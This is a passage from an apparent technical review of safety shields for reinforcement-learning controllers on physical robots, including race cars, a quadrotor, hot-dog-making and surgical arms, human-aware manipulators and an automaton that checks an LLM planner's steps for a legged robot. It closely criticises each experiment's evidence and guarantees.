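The researchers also ended each episode, the unit of experience in reinforcement learning, at an intervention rather than at the usual crash or finished lap. The next episode starts from wherever the car is. The learning algorithm discards the step in which the path follower steered, because the policy's proposed action didn't cause what happened next. One lap can contain dozens of failures to learn from, and nobody has to return the car to the start after each one.

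The simulation experiments compared this method with conventional training on four scaled-down Formula 1 circuits, with three random seeds for each. Conventional training ran for 40,000 steps and shielded training for 6,000. Each trained policy then drove 20 test laps without the shield. On the Monaco circuit, the policies trained with the shield completed 57 of 60 laps (95%), and the conventionally trained policies completed 42 (70%). In a similar comparison in the dissertation, there were an average of 48 crashes during conventional training and none during shielded training.

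However, the conventional policies also had a different reward, which combined points for progress, a bonus for finishing a lap and a penalty for crashing. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the simpler reward and the shorter episodes. The better policies still failed to complete 5% of laps, which matters for safety. Training with a shield produced policies that drove better, but the safety guarantee applied only while the shield was on.

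### Two laps on the real track

For the hardware test, Evans and colleagues put an untrained network on the car and let it drive two laps at 2 metres per second, which took about 800 steps. The onboard computer couldn't train the network while the car was moving, so the car stopped after every 20 steps. The session took about ten minutes, and the car didn't crash.

Computing took up most of those ten minutes. At ten steps per second, 800 steps are 80 seconds of driving, or 160 metres at 2 metres per second. The actual distance was probably a little shorter, because the car had to restart about 40 times and later test laps on this track measured 62 to 66 metres, which makes two laps about 130 metres. The car never drove for more than two seconds, or about four metres, without stopping. The stops may have helped the shield by giving the position estimate time to settle.

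Each intervention reduced the reward by one point, so the reward curve from the physical car also shows how often the shield intervened. The shield corrected the policy frequently at first and much less after about 400 steps. This is better evidence for the shield than a crash-free run by a competent driver would be, because an untrained network steering at 2 metres per second would soon hit a wall without the shield. But Evans and colleagues describe only one training session on the car, and how much safety such a short run can establish is a statistical question.

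Next, they removed the shield and compared the policy with one trained conventionally in simulation for 30,000 steps. Both policies drove the physical car on the training track and on a shorter track that neither had been trained on.

| Physical test | Trained in simulation | Trained on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Training track: distance | 65.7 m | 61.6 m |
| Training track: lap time | 35.5 s | 32.5 s |
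| Training track: mean steering angle | 0.22 rad | 0.06 rad |
| New track: distance | 18.8 m | 17.3 m |
| New track: lap time | 12.8 s | 10.1 s |
| New track: mean steering angle | 0.31 rad | 0.09 rad |

The policy trained on the car drove more smoothly on both tracks, while the other policy wove from side to side and nearly crashed several times. One of the figures for the new track looks wrong, because Evans and colleagues set the speed to 1.5 metres per second, but 17.3 metres in 10.1 seconds is about 1.7 metres per second.

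They conclude that training on the car bypasses the gap between simulation and reality, but the data support a weaker conclusion. The simulation-trained policy wove just as badly in the simulator, with a mean steering angle of 0.30 radians on the training track, so the move to a real car can't have caused the weaving. The different rewards are a likelier explanation. A fairer comparison would have used a policy trained with the shield in simulation and then transferred to the car.

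The training session is the relevant evidence on safety, because no shield was running during the test laps. Those laps show how well the policy learned to drive.

### A shield without a grid

Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection*, tested a different kind of shield on the same type of car. While the car drives, this shield computes its reachable set, which contains every position the car could occupy over the next two seconds, given all the speeds and steering angles available to it. The shield uses no grid or precomputed safe set. It tracks which commands lead to which part of the reachable set, so it can identify the unsafe commands when the set overlaps an obstacle. If the policy proposes an unsafe command, the shield replaces it with the nearest safe one. This keeps the correction as small as possible, whereas the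 path follower on the other car may steer quite differently from the policy.

This shield also allows for disturbances. Kochdumper and colleagues recorded the real car's movements and chose error bounds for the model and the sensors that covered everything in the recordings. The model is therefore based more closely on the real machine than the WiFi car's model, which used assumed leader speeds. However, the bounds may not cover conditions absent from the recordings, such as a wet floor.

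The shield gets its obstacle data from the laser scans, so it can react to objects that aren't on any map. Evans and colleagues' safe set is specific to one track, and they would have to recompute it if someone left a box there.

These advantages require more computing time. Choosing a safe command took 0.14 seconds on average, longer than the other car's control interval, and Kochdumper and colleagues limited the speed to 0.5 metres per second. The guarantee also ends after two seconds, or one metre at top speed. A command can be safe for that long and still leave the car with no safe way to continue. Kochdumper and colleagues suggest requiring every plan to end at a standstill, or adding a separate emergency planner.

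The grid method checks safety over an unlimited time horizon but assumes that nothing disturbs the car, while the reachable-set method allows for disturbances but checks only the next two seconds. A full safety game would account for disturbances over an unlimited horizon, but it would need more computation.

Kochdumper and colleagues tested a policy trained in simulation, without the shield, on four maps similar to the real room. On the physical car, this policy hit an obstacle. With the shield on, the car avoided the obstacle and reached its goal. The unshielded run is a useful control because it shows that the policy could crash without the shield. They don't say how often they repeated either run, and their plot of the experiment shows a single stationary obstacle.

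### Later work on the same car

Low speed and constant stops limited the two-lap experiment. Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues (2025) removed both limits in *Drive Fast, Learn Faster*. Their F1Tenth car learned while driving at more than 6.5 metres per second and, after about 20 minutes of training, beat the best previous lap times by up to 11.5%. Its policy only adjusts the commands of a conventional controller, which makes the task easier.

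Their safety filter is much simpler than a computed safe set. If the car's heading differs too much from that of a reference line, the conventional controller takes over until the car is back on course. The permitted difference grows after a successful lap and shrinks after the car leaves the track. The method allows the car to cross the boundary sometimes and uses the run-off area beyond it as a buffer. By the criteria for a shield, the filter is a hand-written rule, but it has worked on a real car at three times the speed of the grid-based shield.

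Evans also developed the grid-based shield for higher speeds, in the dissertation and in *Safe reinforcement learning for high-speed autonomous racing* (Evans, Jordaan and Engelbrecht, 2023). The dissertation's tests at up to 8 metres per second were in simulation. The shield again prevented all crashes by a random driver, but it also slowed down a good driver. A path follower on the racing line lapped Monaco in 35.7 seconds without the shield and 50.0 seconds with it.

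Nobody appears to have tested a grid-based safe set on the physical car at such speeds. Newer methods replace the grid with a neural network that approximates the safe set, which avoids huge tables but introduces approximation errors. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) uses a car model with an explicit disturbance, so the game again has a second player, and applies the result to a physical F1Tenth car with a speed limit of 1.5 metres per second.

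Racing against opponents remains harder. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) tested a learned filter in 1,000 simulated F1Tenth races, and 98% were safe. Its hardware experiment used a four-legged robot jumping over gaps, so the result for cars comes only from simulation.

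## A quadrotor test with a bound on the abstraction error

The grid for the model race car came without a bound on how far the real car could stray from it. In *Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games*, Zhong, Cao and colleagues (2022) calculated such a bound for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, and then flew it with a learned policy. They describe this as the first use of their abstraction-based design on a physical test-bed.

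The design is called Safe-visor, after its two parts. The safety advisor is the fallback, and at every step it computes the action most likely to keep the rule. The supervisor sends either the policy's action or the advisor's to the drone. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo, 2019) describes an early version that handled only rules of the form "stay inside this set" and did not bound the error from the grid. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) added automata and the bound. Both versions ran only in simulation.

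### The drone, the vehicle and the rule

The drone has to follow a moving ground vehicle. The model treats the north-south and east-west axes separately. On each axis, the state is the drone's position $p$ and speed $v$ relative to the vehicle, and it changes every 0.1 seconds:

$$p' = p + 0.1\,v + 0.005\,(u-w) + 0.004\,n_1, \qquad v' = v + 0.1\,(u-w) + 0.045\,n_2$$

Here $u$ is the drone's acceleration, up to 2.5 metres per second squared either way, and $w$ is the vehicle's, up to 0.6. The random numbers $n_1$ and $n_2$ follow a standard normal distribution. Zhong and colleagues set the size of the noise from trials on the test-bed. The vehicle is the second player in the safety game and chooses its acceleration after the drone has chosen. The drone can't stay safe just by hovering, because the vehicle can drive away.

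On the east axis, the drone must stay within 0.5 metres of the vehicle for one minute, or 600 steps. The north axis also requires that if the drone comes within 0.3 metres, it must be within 0.4 metres one step later and within 0.45 metres after two. This clause needs memory, because a distance of 0.42 metres can be acceptable or a violation depending on where the drone was just before. Neither of the model cars had a rule that needed memory. However, this clause is easy to satisfy, because going from 0.3 to 0.4 metres in one step takes a relative speed of about 1 metre per second, and the grid covers speeds only up to 0.4.

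Each grid cell covers 2 centimetres in position and 2 centimetres per second in speed, which gives 2,000 cells per axis. A single grid for both axes would need 4 million. According to a second account of the experiment, in *Towards Safe AI* by Zhong, Cao and colleagues (2023), the advance computation took about 1.2 hours for the east axis and 5.2 hours for the north. This difference is roughly as expected, because the north automaton has four good states and the east has one.

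### Keeping the drone close to its model

While the drone flies, the software runs the finite model alongside it. Two numbers, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, describe how closely the drone and the model match. If the drone and the model are close at one step, then at the next step their outputs, which here are positions, differ by at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. This $\varepsilon$ is a distance, unlike the risk threshold with the same symbol in earlier sections. The idea comes from *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations* (Haesaert, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate, 2016).

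The drone stays close because a correction steers it towards the model. When the advisor picks acceleration $\hat u$ for the model, the drone receives

$$u = \hat u - 16.66\,(p-\hat p) - 4.83\,(v-\hat v)$$

where $\hat p$ and $\hat v$ are the model's position and speed. If the drone is 1 centimetre further north than the model, for example, its northward acceleration drops by 0.17 metres per second squared.

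For the largest mismatch that the method allows, this correction can take 1.29 of the drone's available 2.5 metres per second squared of acceleration, which leaves 1.21 for the model's own actions. Both papers give the model's limit as 0.12, which is probably a misprint for 1.2, because a model drone limited to 0.12 could not keep up with a vehicle that accelerates at 0.6.

For the quadrotor, Zhong and colleagues obtained $\varepsilon = 0.0674$ metres and $\delta = 0$. $\delta$ can be zero even though normally distributed noise has no upper limit, because the model receives the same noise as the drone at each step and the noise cancels out of the difference between them. Only rounding errors remain, and those have a known maximum. Rounding a position to the centre of its cell shifts it by at most 1 centimetre, but errors from successive steps accumulate before the correction removes them,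 so the bound is 6.7 centimetres.

A finer grid gives a smaller $\varepsilon$. In the 2021 simulations of an electric motor, Zhong and colleagues reduced $\varepsilon$ from 0.50 to 0.076 by refining the grid from 10-by-10 to 60-by-60. The supervisor's average computing time per step roughly doubled, from 0.24 to 0.50 milliseconds.

### From a rule for the model to a rule for the drone

If the model stays within 0.45 metres of the vehicle and the drone stays within 0.05 metres of the model, then the drone stays within 0.5 metres of the vehicle. To guarantee a rule for the drone, one therefore proves a stricter rule for the model, tightened by $\varepsilon$, and subtracts the probability that the two ever drift apart. For a run of $N$ steps, the theorem of Haesaert and colleagues gives

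$$P(\text{drone within } 0.5) \;\geq\; P(\text{model within } 0.5-\varepsilon) \;-\; \big(1-(1-\delta)^{N+1}\big)$$

The exponent is $N+1$ because the starting state counts too.

In an invented case with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.001$, suppose the model stays within 0.45 metres with probability 0.99. Over 100 steps, the chance that the model and the drone drift apart at some point is at most $1 - 0.999^{101}$, or about 0.096, so the drone keeps its rule with probability at least 0.894. If the model does equally well over 600 steps, or one minute, the subtracted term grows to 0.452 and the guarantee falls to 0.538. To keep that term to 0.01 over 600 steps, $\delta$ would have to be below about 0.000017.

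The real experiment has $\delta = 0$, so it avoids this loss entirely. That leaves only the tightening, which requires the model to stay within 0.5 − 0.0674 = 0.4326 metres. For rules with memory, the tightening happens inside the automaton. If the model is so close to a boundary that the drone could be on either side, the calculation uses the worse side.

A positive $\delta$ can still be worth accepting because it allows a much smaller model. In a simulated example with two cars, the 2021 paper reduced three state variables to one with $\delta = 0.01$, which shrank the grid from a million states to 101. This works for a short manoeuvre, but over 600 steps the same $\delta$ would guarantee almost nothing, since $0.99^{601}$ is about 0.002.

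### A risk budget for the whole flight

The user sets $\eta$, the highest acceptable probability of breaking the rule at any time during the run. When the policy proposes an acceleration, the supervisor makes two checks:

1. It looks for a model action that would keep the model close to the drone if the drone carried out the proposal. If there isn't one, it rejects the proposal, because the guarantee depends on that closeness.
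2. It estimates the risk of the whole run as $1 - C_1 C_2$ and accepts the proposal if this is at most $\eta$.

$C_1$ is a lower bound on the probability that the drone stays safe through the steps already flown, given the actions taken. $C_2$ is a lower bound on the probability that it stays safe from now on if it carries out the proposal and the advisor then flies the rest of the run. Both bounds assume worst-case vehicle behaviour.

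Suppose $\eta = 0.01$ and $C_1$ has fallen to 0.996. A proposal with $C_2 = 0.995$ brings the total risk to about 0.009, and the supervisor accepts it. A proposal with $C_2 = 0.993$ brings the risk to about 0.011, so the drone receives the advisor's action instead.

$C_1$ never rises again, so surviving a risky step doesn't restore the budget. This solves the problem of the robot that passes through four states, each with a risky action. With $\eta = 0.1$, the supervisor allows the first action, which has a 10% chance of failure. A second would raise the total chance of failure to 19%, so the supervisor rejects it. The WiFi car's shield could not limit total risk this way because its threshold was fixed.

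Zhong and colleagues prove that the probability of a violation in the model with continuous positions and speeds is at most $\eta$, however the vehicle drives. The proof requires that the advisor could achieve $\eta$ by flying alone. The guarantee also makes the supervisor stricter than some policies need, because it has no information about what the policy would have done in states the flight never reached. Heck and colleagues illustrated this difficulty with two rooms.

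For the quadrotor, $\eta$ was 0.01 on each axis, so the chance of breaking at least one of the two rules could be as high as 0.02.

### The flights

A Vicon motion-capture system, which tracks objects with cameras around a room, measured the drone's position and velocity. A desktop computer ran the policy, the supervisor and the advisor, and sent the chosen accelerations to the drone. The vehicle drove in a clover-leaf pattern. It may have been a virtual target, because neither paper lists a ground vehicle among the test-bed's equipment.

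Zhong and colleagues trained the policy, a neural network, in simulation by reinforcement learning. The policy chose a target position and speed, and a simple controller converted these into an acceleration.

| Test | Controller | Runs that kept the rule, with shield | Runs that kept the rule, without shield | Accepted proposals (east / north) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 100,000 runs | random accelerations | 100% | 0% | 70.51% / 70.03% |
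| Simulation, 10,000 runs | learned policy | 100% | 100% | 92.75% / 92.40% |
| Physical drone | learned policy | 100% | 0% | 2.50% / 8.00% |

On the physical drone, the shield's computation averaged 4.2 milliseconds per step for the east axis and 3.4 for the north, well within the 100-millisecond step.

Neither paper gives the number of flights. The acceptance rates of 2.5% and 8% are exactly 15 and 48 out of 600 steps, which would fit a single one-minute flight but doesn't rule out several. The 2022 paper gives no success rate for the physical tests. The 2023 paper gives 100% with the shield and 0% without, but each percentage could describe a single flight.

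In the unshielded flight, the policy broke the rule, even though it had kept it in every simulated run. With the shield on, the advisor flew the drone almost the whole time. Zhong and colleagues point out that the learned policy can still be used under the shield, but the shield rejected 92% to 97.5% of the policy's proposals, so the policy contributed very little. The shielded flight is better evidence for the advisor and its model than for letting a policy choose most of the actions.

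Zhong and colleagues suggest that the policy flew badly because its training simulator left out noise and disturbances. That is plausible, but the acceptance rates are strikingly low, given that the supervisor accepted about 70% of randomly chosen accelerations in simulation. The policy may also have used up the risk budget early, which would have forced the supervisor to reject nearly everything afterwards. Another possibility is that the real drone moved differently from the shield's model, which would have brought it into riskier states more often. A record of when the supervisor accepted proposals would help separate these explanations, but neither paper provides one.

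### Where the bound stops

The bound covers the error from dividing positions, speeds and accelerations into cells, and the probability calculation covers the assumed kind of noise. Both assume the equations of motion are correct.

An error in the equations would be hard to notice in this design, because the gap between drone and model would not show it. After each step, the software compares the measured motion with the predicted motion, treats the difference as noise and gives the model the same push. If a draught moves the drone 3 centimetres, the model moves 3 centimetres too, and the two stay within $\varepsilon$ of each other. But if the noise is assumed to have a standard deviation of 4 millimetres, a push of 3 centimetres should almost never happen, so the supervisor would use a probability of violation that is far too low.

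A better check would examine the recovered noise itself. If the model is right, the noise should be independent from one step to the next and have the assumed standard deviations. Zhong and colleagues estimated the size of the noise from trials, but they don't report whether the noise during the flights matched that estimate.

Some mismatch is likely. A quadrotor accelerates sideways by tilting, which takes time, but in the model a commanded acceleration takes effect at once. A gust can last for many steps, but the modelled noise is independent from step to step. The model also has no delay between the ground computer and the drone, and it assumes the state is known exactly. Motion capture nearly achieves this indoors, but a drone outdoors would have to rely on less accurate sensors.

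No group appears to have repeated this test outside a laboratory. The University of Houston's *New Autonomous Monitor Prevents Drone Crashes in Real Time* describes a different safety system, which intervenes when something unexpected, such as a gust of wind, pushes a quadrotor off course. DroneXL (2026) reports that that system's tests also took place on a laboratory test-bed, with motion limited to a couple of axes. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) reports real-world collision-avoidance tests with aircraft closing at up to 144 kilometres per hour. ViSafe is a camera-based system for avoiding other aircraft, so those flights don't test the quadrotor's $\varepsilon$ or its noise model.

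## Robot arms

The quadrotor's grid stayed small because Zhong and colleagues treated the drone's two axes separately. Engineers can't treat a robot arm's joints separately, because whether the elbow hits a shelf also depends on the shoulder's angle, and the gripper's position depends on every joint before it. A grid for an arm therefore has to include every combination of joint angles.

### How the grid grows with each joint

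An arm with seven joints and 10 cells per joint has $10^7$, or 10 million, position states. This is manageable, since Könighofer and colleagues report that current shielding methods can handle models with billions of states. But a moving arm takes time to stop, so the shield must also track the speed of each joint. Ten speed cells per joint bring the total to $10^{14}$. Adding one movable object, with 10 cells for each of its three coordinates, brings it to $10^{17}$, which must then be multiplied by the number of states in the safety automaton.

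Ten cells per joint are also far too few. If a joint turns through 340 degrees, each cell covers 34 degrees. At the end of an outstretched arm 80 centimetres long, that is an arc of 47 centimetres, so the shield couldn't distinguish a gripper touching a cup from one nearly half a metre away. With 100 cells per joint, the arc shrinks to about 5 centimetres, but the joint positions alone require $10^{14}$ states.

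The usual solution is to combine an automaton with a continuous method. The automaton tracks the order of events, such as whether the robot has already picked up the cup, and the continuous method prevents collisions by calculating with distances instead of cells. The automaton can stay small because it contains no joint angles.

### Two robots make a hot dog

Li, Serlin and colleagues (2019), in *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning*, used this division of work on two physical robots. A seven-joint Jaco arm had to switch on a grill, put a sausage on it, move away, wait five minutes, place the sausage in a bun, add ketchup and switch the grill off. A Baxter robot had to wait until the hot dog was ready and a customer was present, then serve it. A green plate in a marked area represented the customer.

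Li and colleagues wrote both tasks in a version of LTL for finite runs. They added general knowledge to the formula, for example that a gripper can't be open and closed at once. They also added a safety requirement that the gripper stay in a safe region, which in the experiment was the inside of a box, excluding an ellipsoid around the grill.

Standard software translated the formulas into automata. The cooking automaton has 22 states and 43 transitions, and the serving automaton has 8 states and 22 transitions. Each transition has a condition, such as "the gripper is inside the ellipsoid". Some transitions lead to a trap state, from which the task can no longer succeed. A trap state corresponds to the bad state in a safety automaton.

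The automaton supplies a list of forbidden regions that changes as the task progresses. In a smaller example from the article, a robot must visit region A or B before region C, and must never enter region D. At the start, entering either C or D would lead to the trap state, so both are forbidden. After the robot has visited A, only D is forbidden.

A control barrier function then keeps the gripper out of those regions. It is a function $h$ of the robot's state that is positive where the robot is safe and negative where it isn't. The distance to the edge of the forbidden region is a natural choice. Every step has to satisfy

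$$h(s_{t+1}) \;\geq\; (1-\alpha)\,h(s_t)$$

where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that limits how quickly the robot may approach the edge.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.2$ and the gripper is 10 centimetres from the grill's ellipsoid. After the next step it must be at least 8 centimetres away, so it can approach by at most 2 centimetres. If the policy proposes moving 5 centimetres straight towards the grill, the program adds the smallest correction that satisfies the condition, which here is 3 centimetres backwards. The gripper therefore moves 2 centimetres. From 8 centimetres away, it can approach by at most 1.6 centimetres. If the policy keeps proposing the same move, the gripper is about 1 centimetre from the ellipsoid's edge after ten steps and never reaches it.

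This is a post-shield, but it corrects the robot much more gently than switching to a separate fallback controller would. Li and Belta (2019) had tested an earlier version in simulation in *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions*. That version also pulled the robot towards its next goal, and if the pull and the barrier conflicted, the program could relax the pull but not the barrier.

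A weakness of the barrier on the hot-dog robots is that each step guards against only the violation closest to happening. In the example with four regions, it blocks whichever of C and D is nearer. Suppose the robot is in a narrow gap, 3 centimetres from C and 3.1 from D. Because C is nearer, the barrier allows a 4-centimetre step away from C that ends inside D. Small steps make this unlikely. Li and colleagues mention the alternative of enforcing every constraint at once, which prevents violations everywhere but can be too restrictive.

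### What ran in simulation and what ran on the robots

All training took place in a simulator, with six hours for cooking and three for serving. The automaton also provided the reward, which rose as the robot came closer to satisfying the condition for the next stage of the task. With the barrier on, the lowest value of $h$ stayed above zero throughout training. Without the barrier, the policies entered forbidden regions and gradually learned to avoid them. The barrier also noticeably raised the success rate of the finished policies. Li and colleagues tested each policy in 30 simulated trials, moving the plates and the ketchup between trials.

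The clean safety record in training is weaker evidence than it seems. The program computes the gripper's path with the same simple motion model that the barrier uses to predict the next step, so the path could hardly break the barrier's condition. A physical arm is a harder test because real motors have to follow that path.

Li and colleagues transferred the policies to the robots without further training. Motion-capture cameras located the plates, the grill and the ketchup, and a webcam with an object detector detected whether a hot dog was ready to serve. No sensor tracked the sausage or the bun. The software used assumed positions for them relative to the tracked objects, so if the sausage had rolled off its plate, the arm would still have reached for the old spot.

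The article describes one example of the robots cooking and serving from start to finish, with an accompanying video. The main text doesn't give the number of physical runs, violations or interventions, or the distance the real gripper kept from the grill. The safety measurements and the comparison of policies with and without the barrier both come from simulation. The physical run shows that the whole system can complete a long task on real arms. It is weak evidence about the barrier, because nobody knows whether the trained policy would have hit anything without it.

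The experiment clearly passes three of the four tests for a hardware demonstration: the rule is an automaton with trap states, the controller is an unverified learned policy, and the system ran on physical machines. It only partly passes the fourth, which is that engineers compute the shield from a model. The constraints come automatically from the automaton, and the barrier uses a model of the gripper's motion, but nobody solved a safety game or computed a winning region.

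The missing game may not matter for this task, because in the motion model a velocity command takes effect at once, so the gripper can always stop. Looking one step ahead is then enough, as it is for the drone that can hover. It would not be enough for a rule that a motionless arm can break, such as "switch the grill off within ten minutes". An arm still holding the ketchup after nine minutes and 59 seconds has no safe next step, and avoiding that situation would require calculating backwards from the deadline to find when the arm must start.

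### Which part carries the safety claim

Whether the automaton makes the arm safer depends on the kind of accident. It doesn't help prevent collisions with the grill, because hitting the grill is forbidden at every stage of the recipe and the rule therefore needs no memory. Li and colleagues could have removed the automaton, kept a fixed ellipsoid around the grill, and had the same protection against collisions. The claim that the arm won't hit the grill therefore depends on the barrier, which in turn depends on the motion model, the measured position of the grill and how accurately the arm follows its path.

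Each of these can fail even when the automaton is correct. The barrier protects a single point on the gripper, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their planner ignores the configuration of the rest of the arm, so the forearm could hit the grill while the gripper stayed outside the ellipsoid. They also note that performance depends on how closely the robot can follow the planned path. In the example with $\alpha = 0.2$, the path comes within 1.5 centimetres of the ellipsoid after nine steps, so an arm that strays by that much could be inside it. A designer could enlarge the forbidden region by the largest tracking error, much as Zhong and colleagues tightened the drone's rule by $\varepsilon$, but Li and colleagues give no such margin.

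The barrier also treats the surroundings as fixed during each step and predicts only the gripper's motion, so it contains no opponent. That is reasonable for a grill, but it would not be reasonable around a person's hand, which can move during a step.

For a rule about order, such as "don't serve before a customer arrives", the claim does depend partly on the automaton, which determines when the barrier stops blocking the serving movement. The weak point is labelling. If the detector mistakes an empty bun in the webcam image for a finished hot dog, the automaton moves to its next state, the barrier lifts, and the Baxter serves the bun, even though every component except the detector has worked as designed.

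Dividing the work between the automaton and the barrier solves the problem of size, but it leaves two separate guarantees. A safety game on a full grid would cover the order of events and the arm's motion in one proof. Here, the automaton's guarantee holds if the labels are right, and the barrier's holds if the motion model is right. A physical test would have to check both assumptions, for instance by placing a misleading object in front of the camera and having a bad policy push the arm towards the grill.

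### A surgical arm with a limit on its steps

Könighofer and colleagues say that shielding has recently reached robotics, citing *Towards Safe Control of Continuum Manipulator Using Shielded Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Yan and colleagues, 2021). The paper's robot is a flexible surgical arm with a bending section 30 millimetres long and 8 millimetres thick. Four motors bend it by pulling cables. Such an arm is hard to model because it deforms when it touches something, so Ji and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of a model. One learned policy controls up-and-down bending and another controls sideways bending, and each can pull or release its cables by 0.1 or 0.2 millimetres per step.

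The shield limits the size of these steps near the target. If the tip is more than 2 millimetres away, the shield leaves the policy's choice unchanged. Closer than that, the largest permitted step is one tenth of the remaining distance, so at 1 millimetre a step of 0.2 millimetres becomes 0.1. The limit never falls below 0.05 millimetres. Ji and colleagues chose the 2-millimetre threshold by trial and error, because a larger one made the arm slow and a smaller one let it oscillate around the target.

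The researchers tried the learning method in simulation first and then trained the policies on data from the physical arm, which took 50 minutes for 100 episodes. A tracking camera located the tip using markers on the arm. In the main comparison, the tip had to trace three shapes, with and without the shield. The table gives the largest error and the root-mean-square error, an average that weights large errors more heavily.

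| Shape | Average error without shield | Average error with shield | Largest error without shield | Largest error with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.68 mm | 0.31 mm | 1.52 mm | 0.38 mm |
| Square | 0.54 mm | 0.28 mm | 0.83 mm | 0.39 mm |
| Infinity sign | 0.71 mm | 0.24 mm | 4.79 mm | 0.36 mm |

This large improvement matters for surgery, where an overshoot of nearly 5 millimetres could injure a patient. The shielded arm also stayed accurate under disturbance. It carried weights of up to 30 grams, almost four times its own weight, and reached three targets 20 times each while pressing into foam. When a plastic rod pushed it twice with 2 newtons of force, the error stayed below 0.7 millimetres.

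However, these experiments contain no violations to count, because Ji and colleagues don't define a safety rule, such as a forbidden region or a maximum contact force. The arm touched the foam and the rod on purpose. The shield doesn't use the position of any obstacle, so if delicate tissue lay between the arm and a target 10 millimetres away, the shield would let the policy's steps through at full size until the tip was within 2 millimetres of the target.

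The experiment has an unverified learned controller and a physical machine, but it fails the other two tests. It has no automaton or computed safe set, and its limit on step size is a hand-written formula. Ji and colleagues cite the paper by Alshiekh and colleagues as the source of their shielding strategy and place their component between the policy and the motors in the same way, but their method has neither the game nor the guarantee. Using the experiment as the robotics example in a review of shields makes the field look further along on hardware than it is.

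### Stopping before a person can reach the arm

Neither of these experiments protects a person who moves near the arm. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) describes a shield designed for that purpose, which uses no automaton or grid. It requires the robot to stop completely before any contact with a person. A person may still walk into the stationary robot, which this rule counts as safe.

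Every 0.2 seconds, the policy proposes a new set of joint angles for a six-joint arm. The shield works 50 times faster. Every 4 milliseconds, it does the following:

1. It takes the next short piece of the intended movement and adds a braking manoeuvre that brings the arm to a full stop.
2. It encloses each part of the arm, over that whole movement, in capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends.
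3. It encloses everywhere the person's body could be by then in further capsules, assuming that no joint of the body moves faster than 2 metres per second.
4. If no capsule of the arm touches one of the person's, the arm carries out the next piece of the movement. Otherwise, it carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed this check.

The arm starts at rest and always has a way to stop that has been checked, so if it is safe at one step, it is also safe at the next. Kochdumper and colleagues had suggested the same safeguard for their race car.

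The required distance follows from the braking time. Under Thumm and Althoff's limits, a joint at full speed needs a little over 0.2 seconds to stop, and in that time a hand can travel about 45 centimetres. The method avoids state explosion by checking one planned movement at a time instead of tabulating states. The computation grows with the number of pairs of robot links and body parts, and an average check takes half a millisecond.

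All the evidence comes from simulation. In one experiment, the unshielded policy had a dangerous collision in about 20% of episodes, and the shielded policy had none in a training run of 6,000 episodes. Both reached their goals about 65% of the time. In another experiment, a person stood in the direct path to the goal. The shielded policy learned to go around the person, while the unshielded one still collided in about a quarter of episodes late in training.

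In every episode, the simulated person followed the same motion-capture recording of somebody walking to a table and using a wrench, shifted by up to 20 centimetres in each direction and delayed by up to a second. The simulated person therefore couldn't react to the robot, and the recording tested only a small part of what the reachable sets are supposed to cover. The proof covers faster and more unusual movements, provided the 2-metre limit holds, the measurements of the person are accurate, and the arm follows its planned trajectory exactly. Thumm and Althoff list tests on actual robots as future work.

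A successor, *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024), permits contact if the moving part of the arm has too little energy to cause pain or injury. The limit depends on the body part and on whether the arm could trap the person against something, because people can withstand contact forces up to 20 times higher when they are free to move away. In their experiments, Thumm and colleagues measured the person's pose with a motion-tracking system, and they report that the contact energy stayed below the injury thresholds. This shield's rule also has no memory, and its safety claim rests on reachable sets.

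### Arm experiments from 2025 and 2026

Few recent experiments appear to have put a temporal-logic shield on a physical arm, and the nearest candidates do something different. In its Franka arm task, *ShieldVLA* (2026) uses a neural network to estimate from camera images how close the arm is to hitting a cylinder. The policy is also learned, and the task runs only in a physics simulator.

*Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues, 2026) uses an LTL automaton and reports experiments in simulation and on a real robot. A learned policy proposes several short movements, and a second network predicts the result of each, such as an open drawer or a lit lamp. The program scores each movement by how close it is likely to bring the automaton to completing the task, with a score of zero for states from which the task can't succeed. The robot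 carries out the movement with the highest score.

A program that ranks actions can still choose one that a shield would block. Suppose a state one step from completion has a value of 0.9 and a state two steps away has a value of 0.81. From the second state, one movement advances the task with probability 0.95 and permanently breaks the rule with probability 0.05, so it scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Another movement safely leaves the task where it is and scores 0.81. The program picks the risky movement, which a shield with a risk threshold of 1% would have rejected. If every proposed movement is bad, the robot still carries out the best of them.

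Zoellner and colleagues offer an optional step for constraints such as a region to avoid, which adjusts the chosen movement to increase its predicted distance from the danger. The prediction comes from a learned model of the robot's motion with no bound on its error, so the adjustment can make a violation less likely but can't rule one out.

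## A legged robot carrying out household errands

On the hot-dog robots, the automaton tracked a recipe and a learned policy moved the gripper. The steps of a household errand must also happen in the right order. The planner that turns an instruction into those steps may be a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) placed an automaton between such a planner and Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics.

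The planner was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. It proposed one named action at a time, such as "walk to bookshelf" or "grab book", and the "safety chip" checked each proposal before the robot carried it out.

### From an English rule to a blocked action

Take the rule "Don't go to the bedside table before going to the bookshelf." The system handles it in seven steps:

1. GPT-4 picks out the phrases that refer to things, and software matches each phrase to the most similar name on a list of known objects.
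2. GPT-4 translates the sentence with letters in place of the names. "Don't go to A before going to B" becomes $\neg\,\text{at}(A)\; W\; \text{at}(B)$. The operator $W$ ("weak until") means that the left side must hold until the right side comes true, or for ever if it never does. Software then puts the names back.
3. Someone who knows LTL checks the formula.
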